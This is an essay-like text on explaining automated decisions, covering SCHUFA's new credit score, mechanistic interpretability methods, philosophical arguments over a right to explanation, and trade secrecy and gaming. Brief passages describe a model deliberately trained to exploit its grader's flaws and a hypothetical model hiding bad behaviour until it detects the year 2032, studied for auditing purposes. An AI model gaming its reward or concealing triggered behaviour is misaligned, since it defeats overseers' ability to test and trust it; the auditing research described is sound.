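*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* argues that an accurate black box with added explanations loses little of what a readable model would have revealed, a conclusion Rudin would resist. Even if that is true on average, a particular applicant may still get a wrong explanation. Rudin's weaker proposal is that a lender should have to measure how much accuracy a readable model would lose before claiming that it needs the black box. This is easy to defend in lending, where the loss is often a percentage point or two.

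### The new SCHUFA score

Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has tried something close to what Rudin recommends. It is a private company with data on more than 68 million people, and banks, landlords and phone companies use its scores. It reformed its scoring method on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

SCHUFA's new credit score uses twelve criteria. Biallo, a German consumer-finance publisher, explains that each criterion carries points and a higher total indicates better creditworthiness. The scale runs from 100 to 999, and people can see their score for free after registering, as Particle.news reported in *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*. The criteria include the age of the person's oldest credit card, how long they have lived at their current address,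 how often companies have asked about their credit, and whether they have missed payments. SCHUFA says it does not use age, origin, gender or name. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that consumers can calculate the total themselves, which they could not do with the old base score.

People still complained about the new SCHUFA score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reviews cases that the federation's advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. Some people said that their scores fell although their finances had not changed, and that they received general replies when they asked which factors were responsible. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts received 695 points. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank. The centres selected striking cases,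 so vzbv warns that they cannot be used to judge how common such problems are.

Anyone can add up the published points, yet a person may still be unable to find out why their score fell. This is probably partly because the points explain only the new score, and many complainants wanted to compare it with the old one. Some also wanted the score justified. The points show that an old credit card helps, but not how much more often people with new cards default, or whether that difference justifies the points. A 22-year-old cannot have held a card for 15 years, so the score can disadvantage young people without using their age.

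The score is also only an input to somebody else's decision. vzbv asks how people are to learn whether their score affects the loan or phone contract they want. A bank may combine the SCHUFA score with its own model and a threshold that it does not disclose. In 2025, when SCHUFA postponed the launch, BIIA, an association of business-information companies, reported that few banks and other companies were using the new score yet. (The litigation over SCHUFA's scores concerns what the law entitles people to know, whichever formula the company uses.)

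SCHUFA has therefore removed one obstacle by no longer keeping its arithmetic secret. This is a real benefit to someone who wants to check an address or a missed payment.

### Taking a trained network apart

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for meaningful units inside a language model's network and then for the connections between them. They cannot start with twelve meaningful criteria, and they cannot rely on asking the model how it reached an answer, since its explanation may not match its calculation.

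Neurons are the obvious units to study, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons that also help represent many other concepts. Researchers call a concept's pattern of activity across the neurons a feature.

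A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these patterns. It takes the list of numbers that one layer produces and rebuilds it as a sum:

layer's activity ≈ strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …

It may have tens of thousands of patterns or more available. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activity accurately and penalises it for using many patterns at once, so only a few have a strength above zero for any given word. Researchers then read the passages in which a pattern is active and give the pattern a label, such as "Texas".

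*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a related tool, the transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce what the layer does to its input, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neuron layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoder features. The resulting model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's in 50% of test cases, after they excluded cases the original got wrong and very easy ones.

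A substitute model that matches the original half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer. So for each prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute departs from the original, which makes the outputs identical. These corrections have no interpretation, and they indicate how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copy, but do not explain, the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another.

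They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. One feature's influence on another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a feature with strength 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the unimportant ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph often still has tens of thousands of connections.

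### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one test, the model answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

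The graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" by two routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate others that promoted the word "Austin". The other route connected Dallas directly to Austin.

A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. With the labels and groups of features already fixed, they suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promoted naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

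In a more demanding test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the original answer, there would be no reason to expect this swap to produce that city.

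The study applied the same approach to longer outputs. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of change elsewhere in the line had no effect. The researchers found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

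Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that developers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, such as its preference for chocolate in recipes. They found features for these flaws active in every conversation between a person and the AI assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant. An auditor would want to find evidence like this, although these researchers already knew what the model had been trained to do.

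The successes Lindsey and colleagues report are a selected sample. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An intervention can show that the Texas features matter, but it can't rule out other contributors, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researchers warn of a very significant likelihood that a safety audit using the method would miss the computation that mattered.

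### Results from 2026

A trained person usually needed an hour or two to understand an attribution graph, and much of that effort went into labelling. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to do the labelling, which makes some of the work faster.

In July, Anthropic announced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that it had found a small set of internal representations with a special role. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that researchers identified the concepts the model was ready to put into words by measuring how each internal pattern affected, on average, the words it went on to produce. *A global emergent workspace in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that once a concept such as France appeared among these representations, the model could use it for many tasks, including recalling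 the country's capital or currency. When the researchers blocked these representations, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The representations give auditors a promising place to look, but most of what the model does, including producing fluent text and recalling simple facts, happens outside them.

The most optimistic claim is that people can study neurons directly, without autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, some of which he helped to produce. He now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars detected a V shape common to both. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately)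 have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. *ADAG* (2026) cites separate work that also favours using neurons, which found that circuits made of neurons were about as compact as those made of autoencoder features.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises objections reported in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. The two figures can both be roughly right, because someone may know what nearly every neuron responds to and still not know how billions of connections combine those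 responses into an answer. Cammarata leaves open how much the combinations matter.

The main negative result comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known patterns, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true patterns, and the best recovered 43%. They found the common patterns and missed the rare ones, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare fault.

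Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed an important part at random values or kept it close to them. The restricted versions did about as well on the standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily people could interpret the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The second result means that a successful change shows that researchers can influence the output, but not that they have found the units the network itself uses. The switch from Texas to California is better evidence than most because it tested a prediction of a particular answer, but tests of this kind should include a comparison with random features.

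Autoencoders may still be useful despite this result, and Anthropic was still adapting them in *Circuits Updates* (2026). But the doubts had already affected priorities at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models and would work on specific problems where it could measure progress.

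### How much understanding is enough

How good a map has to be depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to fix the answer about Dallas needs to find one mechanism that controls it, and can confirm the finding with an intervention. A developer who wants to promise that a model will never behave dangerously also has to rule out every mechanism that could make it do so, including those that have never been active in a test. The unexplained corrections and attention patterns in an attribution graph are tolerable when fixing one answer, but they could invalidate a promise about all of the model's behavior.

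*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) proposes a task close to the harder purpose. Researchers use a model's internals to estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in random testing. One of Hilton's examples is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing in 2026 would not reveal this, but someone who understood the internals might find it. So far Hilton's team has tried its methods on language models with one to four layers.

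In a convincing demonstration on a large model, one team could train hidden faults into some copies of the model and leave others alone. A second team, not told which copies had faults, would examine the internals and write down what each copy will do on inputs that nobody has run, including rare ones. These predictions would have to be more accurate than predictions made by people who had only watched the model's behaviour or who used random features. The second team would also have to report how often it missed a fault or found one that was not there, because a regulator needs those error rates to decide whether the method is good enough for a given use. None of the 2026 results includes such figures for a frontier model.

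## The view that people are owed an explanation

Even if the lender can explain the refusal, it may prefer to send a letter without reasons, because that is cheaper and invites fewer arguments. Many philosophers and lawyers think this would wrong the applicant. They disagree about why, and therefore about what the lender would have to say and to whom.

### A fair chance to answer

Due process is the principle that an authority must follow a fair procedure before it harms someone. It supports a short argument for explanation:

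1. An organisation whose decision can seriously harm a person must give that person a fair chance to answer the case against them.
2. Nobody can answer a case they do not know.
3. The organisation therefore owes the person its reasons for the decision.

The lawyers Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale applied the principle to credit scores in *The Scored Society* (2014). They argued that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge inaccurate scores, and that regulators should be able to test the scoring systems.

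The conclusion concerns one decision about one person, so it would not oblige the lender to publish its general rule or defend its use of a model. In some American cases, defendants could not question the COMPAS risk score as they could have questioned a human witness. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) reports that people still debate whether this violates due process.

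The first premise has exceptions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on an Australian public law blog, gives the example of a driver filmed going through a red light, who doesn't need a full account of why the ticket arrived. An explanation can also be unnecessary when little is at stake. A loan refusal can matter a great deal, but the premise is harder to defend for a private lender than for a court, because the lender takes away nothing the applicant already had.

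### Planning and self-defence

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who were fired could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Because he does not know the rules, he cannot obey them or show that he has done so.

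Vredenburgh calls what he lacks informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to tell decision-makers what matters to you, to plan around their rules, and to get their mistakes corrected. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People cannot realistically avoid some institutions that have power over their prospects.
2. Such an institution is fair and legitimate only if the people subject to it can engage in informed self-advocacy.
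3. They need explanations to do so, and other kinds of information would not protect them as well.
4. Providing explanations does not cost anyone more than it is reasonable to ask.
5. The institution therefore owes explanations to the people subject to it.

This argument covers private organisations that control something people need for a decent life, which often includes credit. It therefore gives a basis for claims against private lenders, which the due process argument lacked. The claim on any one lender is weaker where banks use many different scoring models, since the applicant can try another bank.

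On this view, most of the explanation the lender owes is general. It has to state its rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or notice when the lender has misapplied it. It also has to say what tends to bring about the outcome the rule is meant to reward, such as the habits that help people repay loans. A borrower who learns only which inputs would raise the score may improve it without becoming any more likely to repay.

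One objection to premise 3 is that evidence of unfairness would be enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was turned down for all of them. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. He had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what the score meant. Someone who loses a job because of a credit score is also unlikely to know that the employer treats it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a bad measure.

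The example supports giving people experts at least as well as it supports giving them explanations, because Behm's father had no explanation either. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation also includes free help from experts. She cites a pilot scheme in Indiana that automated welfare decisions. Claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. An adviser who sees many such cases can also spot a pattern that no single claimant could.

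Vredenburgh also relies on experts to address the cost of explanations. A detailed explanation is too hard for most people to use, a simple one may be wrong, and one written for each person is expensive. She therefore asks institutions only for a high-level description of their rules, which experts would help people apply. For a neural network, though, that description may have to come from a simpler model that imitates it, and Rudin objects that such imitations can be wrong. Vredenburgh tolerates some inaccuracy when an institution is handing out benefits. When it imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out a procedure whose rules they have no chance to learn.

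### Justifying public power

Governments owe more than this, on a third argument, because they act in the public's name:

1. People who exercise public power must be able to justify its use to the public.
2. The public can judge a justification only if it can know how officials use the power, and can challenge them.
3. Officials who decide with the help of an algorithm exercise power through it.
4. They therefore owe the public a justification for the algorithm as well.

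The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a version of the second premise. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, he holds that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, reads Lazar as asking whether a system follows proper procedure, meaning that its rules are clear and accessible, it avoids discrimination, and someone with authority approved it.

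Pamuk thinks the public should sometimes reject a system even if it passes those tests. When the Covid-19 pandemic stopped British school-leaving exams, officials used an algorithm to assign grades from each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their students. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk says the algorithm broke no law. But the government had explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of past years, and people could trace the unequal results to those aims. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

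People wrote this algorithm's rules, so its results were easier to trace to a choice than a neural network's would be. But the public was angry about the choice of target, and officials have to choose a target for a trained model too.

Pamuk lists five things that someone might justify about an automated decision:

- why it was right in this case
- the rule that produced it
- the goal that the system pursues
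- how developers trained the system towards that goal, and how well it does
- the system's effects on society

She wants officials to concentrate on the last three. Their account should be intelligible to the public. It should also be normative, meaning that it defends the system by appeal to values such as fairness, and systemic, meaning that it covers the data, staff and results as well as the model.

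### Dependence on the state and on experts

Pamuk makes this demand out of dissatisfaction with the two kinds of explanation most reformers recommend. One is the counterfactual explanation, which its defenders say gives people more control over their lives. Pamuk agrees that it helps people get what they want, but says it also gives the state more power over them.

Authorities might take a child away from its parents because an algorithm predicts harm. If the parents learn from a counterfactual explanation that they could avoid this by moving house or seeking psychiatric treatment, they have little real choice, and they cannot ask why moving would make the child safer. Usually many different changes would reverse a decision, so whoever designs the explanation also chooses which ones the parents hear about. Caseworkers can also give intrusive advice, but parents can argue with them.

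This objection is much weaker in the refused applicant's case. Advice to clear a late payment intrudes little on private life and is obviously connected with lending. The objection would be stronger if the lender told people to change their friends or move to a different neighbourhood.

The other remedy is technical disclosure, such as publishing the model's design and the weight of each input. Pamuk says this gives laypeople too much information, most of it technical, and too little of what they need to interpret it. The public then depends on experts to select and explain the information, and those experts often work for the firms that built the system. The experts also have to decide what counts as bias, which is partly a political question.

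A county in Pennsylvania uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The county released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, but other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and credited staff who distrusted the tool with reducing the effect of those disparities. The families most affected had no public forum where officials defended their choices.

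In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In about six weeks, 1,400 students reportedly lost their visas. Pamuk considers what each type of explanation would offer in this case. A counterfactual would identify the phrases that led to a student losing the visa, and other students would learn from it what not to say. A technical disclosure might reveal that verses from the Quran counted heavily, but experts would have to work out whether that showed bias. She wants officials to explain how they defined "pro-Hamas", whether the system affects some nationalities more than others, and how many wrongly revoked visas they would accept to avoid missing one sympathiser.

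Answering the second of those questions still requires a statistician with access to the data, so the public still depends on experts under Pamuk's alternative. But it makes an official accountable for the choice, and voters are better able to judge that choice than a list of weights.

### What the lender would have to say

The three arguments would require the lender to tell different people different things:

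| Argument | Who is entitled to hear | What the lender would have to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | The applicant | That a late payment and a short credit history led to the refusal, and how to dispute either |
| Planning and self-defence | Anyone who may apply | The points and the threshold of 45, the reasons for them, and what helps people repay |
| Public power | The public, if the state runs the lender | Why it uses a score, what it is trying to achieve, and which groups it refuses more often as a result |

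These duties do not replace one another. If the late payment really belongs to someone with the same name, the applicant needs the reasons for this refusal, and a public debate about the goals of lending will not help. But those reasons leave out the fact that the two problems take off more points together than they do separately. The general rule would show this, and the applicant could then ask why.

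### Causes and justifications

A technical tool might report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% to a lender's refusal. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that this does not give the consumer what the law should provide. It describes what influenced the model's output, but does not explain whether the lender may consider age, or why it should.

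Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the case they make for it). A judge has to set out facts and law that support the ruling, but doesn't have to provide a record of the brain activity or stray thoughts that accompanied it. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report that the expert decided the matter, and Górski would expect the same of a bank that relies on a credit score.

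A justification in this sense combines the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. The invented lender's justification might be that the applicant missed a payment in March, that past borrowers with a missed payment and a short history defaulted much more often, and that the law permits lenders to consider both. The applicant could then deny the missed payment, question the statistics or dispute the law, whereas a list of weights would give them much less to challenge.

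However, the lender could write such a letter whatever the model had done. If the model refused the applicant because of a postcode, a paragraph about the late payment would be false, however well argued. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes further than Górski and calls explanation rights misleading because legal and machine reasoning do not match. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with added rules to limit their errors, but this would make persuasive letters even easier to produce.

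A judge's written reasons must support the ruling on their own, and an appeal court can overturn it if they don't. An investigator could test the lender's letter in a similar way by looking at applicants with the same late payment and history but a different postcode. If the lender approved them, the letter did not give the real reason. This test needs causal information about the model, so a justification cannot replace a causal account. Górski concludes that the right should include both, although his title suggests that one could replace the other.

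### The case against a right

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that governments must offer reasons all citizens could accept), and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. They say each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what its supporters want.

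The lender example illustrates the last of these charges. If the aim is to stop discrimination, an audit of 10,000 decisions will probably find more of it than 10,000 letters to applicants. A right to see and correct records would address inaccuracies directly. Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right apply a double standard by demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. Pamuk can answer that she asks officials to defend an algorithm by the standards citizens apply to any new policy, such as a change to welfare benefits.

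Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. Even if they are rare, nobody knows in advance which refusals are unjustified, so a lender may have to explain all of them to reach those few. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on the burden. A lender with a published points table can explain every refusal with almost no effort, so the objection has little force there. It is much stronger against a duty that would force a hospital to give up a more accurate model.

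In *Transparency*, a chapter of *Artificial Justice*, Dancy (2023) argues that to justify using an algorithm on other people, one needs to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. If it predicts what a person will do, one also needs to know which facts influence the prediction. Testers can measure the first two statistically and find the influential facts by changing the inputs, so nobody has to analyze the code.

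This is only a partial rejection, because the influential facts are much of what the applicant wanted to know, and Vredenburgh does not ask the lender to explain its code either. But even accuracy is hard to establish in lending. The lender finds out whether people repay only if it approves them, so it cannot tell from its records how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) replies to the view that good results are enough. It recommends against systems that largely make the decision and leave people to check the output, but accepts opaque AI in supporting roles, even for high-risk decisions, provided that people can explain what they decide. The lender's model might flag parts of an application that need a closer look, while a loan officer decides and gives reasons. Applicants would still get an explanation, but the lender would lose much of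 the speed it bought the model for.

### Contesting a decision without knowing its grounds

Walmsley tentatively suggests that where nobody can explain a system's inner workings, the power to contest its outputs may serve instead of an explanation, because people can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it. He describes three ways to provide this power. Humans can review decisions, developers can ask users during testing whether the system seems accurate and fair, and developers can feed successful challenges back into training as errors so that the system makes fewer of them.

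Music services already do something like the third. When a listener says they dislike a recommended song, the service adjusts. The listener doesn't need to know why the song was recommended, because they are the best judge of whether they like it. People could also object when Google Translate turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse", because they could see the fault in the output.

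A refused borrower is in a worse position, because the score predicts something that has not happened and every refused applicant could say "I would have repaid." Walmsley suggests that loans repaid despite a bad prediction could serve as feedback, but a refused applicant gets no loan to repay. He also acknowledges that courts and defendants want different things, whereas a music service and its listeners mostly want the same things.

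What the applicant needs to know depends on the complaint. They need to see the record to show that the late payment is someone else's, and they need to know the rule to object to it. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A seasonal worker who earned everything in summer appeared to have an income all winter and received a demand to repay benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

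Complaints of discrimination usually depend on a pattern across many decisions, and an applicant with a single refusal letter has no way to see that pattern. Walmsley accepts that unfairness in a single decision is harder to show than a general bias, because the decision-maker can often defend the one case plausibly.

Walmsley is right to the extent that none of these complaints requires anyone to know how the model calculates. But each requires the applicant or an ally to know something about the grounds of the decision (the data, the rule, or how the lender treats other people). The second premise of the due process argument therefore holds if "the case" means these grounds and not the model's internal workings.

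The exception is a request for someone to look at the application again, which the applicant can make without knowing anything about how it was scored. A reviewer who does not know why the score was 20 can either defer to it, which makes the review pointless, or decide afresh. A reviewer who decides afresh will have reasons and could give them to the applicant.

Even then, Vredenburgh observes, an appeals process is useless to people who cannot tell whether they should use it. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them because of a mistake in their records, and an appeal takes a day's work. Without reasons, those 50 cannot tell that they have a better case for appeal than the other 950. If the refusal letter gives a late payment as the reason, someone who has never paid late will see the mistake at once.

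## The view that some secrecy is justified

Naming the late payment in a refusal letter does the lender almost no harm, but the lender might have four objections to publishing its points table, its model's parameters or its training records. Rivals could copy a model it paid to develop. Applicants could raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. The records would expose the finances of past customers. Criminals could use technical details to attack the lender's systems or get past its fraud checks.

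Each reason for secrecy concerns harm that a particular kind of recipient might do, so a good reason to withhold the parameters from a competitor may not justify withholding them from a judge.

### What trade secret law protects

The lender's points table is valuable because rivals don't have it. It therefore counts as a trade secret if people in the business can't easily learn what it contains and the lender takes reasonable steps to protect it, such as restricting who can open the file and having staff sign confidentiality agreements. The lender does not have to register the table.

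As Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains, a patent stops everyone else from using an invention, but only for twenty years. The inventor must also publish how it works. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it, but the law protects it only against people who get it improperly, for example by spying or fraud. A rival who develops the same points table independently can use it freely.

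Software firms often prefer secrecy because they cannot always patent their technology, and patents are expensive to obtain and enforce. Copyright covers the text of a program but not the method it carries out. It is doubtful whether copyright covers parameters, since they are produced by training and not written by a person. It does not cover individual facts in the training data, such as whether a borrower repaid. In *Secrecy Is Dead*, the legal scholar Derek Bambauer predicted that changes in patent law would force innovators to rely on trade secrets, and this seems to be happening in AI. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets partly because other intellectual property law gives AI so little protection. Prosecutors also bring trade secret cases, and in January 2026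 a California jury convicted a former Google engineer of trade secret theft and economic espionage, as Notter (2026) reports in *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide*.

Not every claim to a trade secret succeeds. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, describes a dispute between two developers of self-driving trucks. One claimed that the arrangement of sensors on its trucks was a secret, although it had shown this to investors in a public presentation. A Texas appeals court compared the sensors to side-view mirrors. The company also claimed its methods for labelling road images, which had been expensive to develop, but the court found that they were of little use to the other firm, whose newer type of network needed far less labelling. The ruling was preliminary and does not mean that a secret loses protection when it becomes outdated.

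How much a firm loses by disclosure depends on what makes its system valuable. A rival that copied SCHUFA's published points would still lack its data. A company whose main asset is a set of parameters could lose much more by publishing them, because anyone with a copy can run the model.

### Proxies and causes

The argument about manipulation applies even to a lender with no competitors. People game a model when they change what it measures without changing what its owner cares about.

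Suppose the lender's model also counted how well applicants kept their phones charged, a proxy that happened to correlate with repayment in the training records. If the lender disclosed this, the refused applicant could raise their score by charging their phone more often, without becoming any more likely to repay. Once enough people did the same, battery level would be of little use for predicting repayment.

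Disclosing that late payments count towards a credit score could have a quite different effect. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes a would-be borrower who learns what improves her score and starts paying debts on time and keeping her borrowing low relative to her salary. Her motive is strategic, but she probably becomes a safer borrower, which also benefits the lender.

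Many inputs fall between these two cases. The refused applicant might pay the next bill on time by borrowing from a cousin, which would improve their payment record but not their finances. Opening a credit card early and never using it would likewise lengthen their credit history without improving their finances. To predict the effect of disclosure, the lender has to know whether changing an input changes the chance of repayment. Its records show only that the input was correlated with repayment among past borrowers, who had no reason to change it to raise their scores.

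### An experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how much is lost by disclosing a formula that people have a reason to game. In Kenya, many people borrow small sums through apps that score them on how they use their phones. The researchers built a similar app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as how often someone called or texted. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, as they explain in an earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Instead, the app paid its 1,557 participants according to what it predicted about them.

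In some weeks participants received a flat payment and had no reason to change their habits. In other weeks the app paid them for a single habit, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, which showed how easily people could change each habit. Payment affected the number of texts they sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers showed the formula to randomly chosen participants, in ordinary words and with a calculator for trying out different habits. One formula in the study's online appendix (2026) started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and added 5 for every 10 calls made.

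The researchers also tested two ways of building the formula. The standard way looks for the habits that best predict income when people behave naturally. The other way anticipates gaming, using this estimate for each habit:

habit after disclosure = natural habit + (payment per action ÷ difficulty of changing the habit)

In the standard formula for high earners, each text sent reduced the payment by 0.395 cents. Dividing this by the estimated difficulty for texts, 0.035, gives about 11, the number of fewer texts a typical participant would be expected to send that week. Each call added 0.625 cents and the difficulty for calls was 0.480, so the same calculation predicts only about one extra call. The adjusted formula therefore cut the weight on texts to 0.107 cents, but the weight on calls only to 0.542 cents.

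Gaming a formula changes the ranking of scores only when some people game it more than others. A participant near the top of the range for gaming ability found it twice as easy to change habits as one near the bottom, so the published formula partly measured skill at gaming. An honest or less technically skilled applicant may therefore lose a loan to someone better at gaming the formula, which is a reason for secrecy separate from the lender's profits.

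The typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, across all the traits it tried to guess, was as follows:

| Formula | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased the error by 23%. Replacing a secret standard formula with a disclosed adjusted one increased it by only 9.3%, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1% to 18%. For someone who already had the adjusted formula, disclosing it would increase the error by about 11%.

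Secrecy made the formula harder to game. Among participants who did not see the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. For example, people trying to look rich sent more texts. Among those who saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded.

These results give the manipulation argument some support, since even a formula designed for disclosure lost accuracy. But the experiment is close to the worst case for disclosure. Participants saw the exact weights and had a calculator, and the researchers' model leaves out behaviour that truly improves the outcome, such as studying for a test. A lender that disclosed the importance of late payments might lose less, or even gain. The size of the loss also may not carry over to lending, because phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes to begin with.

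### How often people can game a model

Cofone and Strandburg argue that governments and companies exaggerate the threat of gaming. Gaming does harm only if a model relies on loose proxies, people can change those proxies and find it worthwhile, and they know enough about how the model combines them. Often at least one of these conditions isn't met.

People cannot change some of the inputs a system uses. A shop that prefers tall candidates for stocking shelves could disclose this, since candidates cannot change their height, and a short candidate could reply that they would be quicker at the lower shelves. Disclosing other inputs adds nothing because their relevance is obvious. Every loan applicant, for example, already knows that lenders care about income. And a drug smuggler who learns that the police look for last-minute tickets bought with cash could book early by card, but the smuggling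 business may depend on cash and short notice.

People also cannot game the choice of what a model predicts. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but its model predicts rearrest for any offence. Disclosing this gives prisoners no way to change it, and lets the public ask whether rearrest is a fair substitute. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations should generally disclose what their models predict. They also recommend disclosing the list of inputs without the weights, as banks and credit bureaus often do.

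Cofone and Strandburg's case for disclosure is weaker for enforcement. If drivers know where the police have set up checkpoints for drunk driving, they can take another road without drinking any less. Tax authorities have a similar reason not to publish what triggers an audit. Even then, an organisation can keep only the sensitive part secret. Cofone and Strandburg mention the discussion site Reddit, which published its code but held back a part that protected its voting system from spammers.

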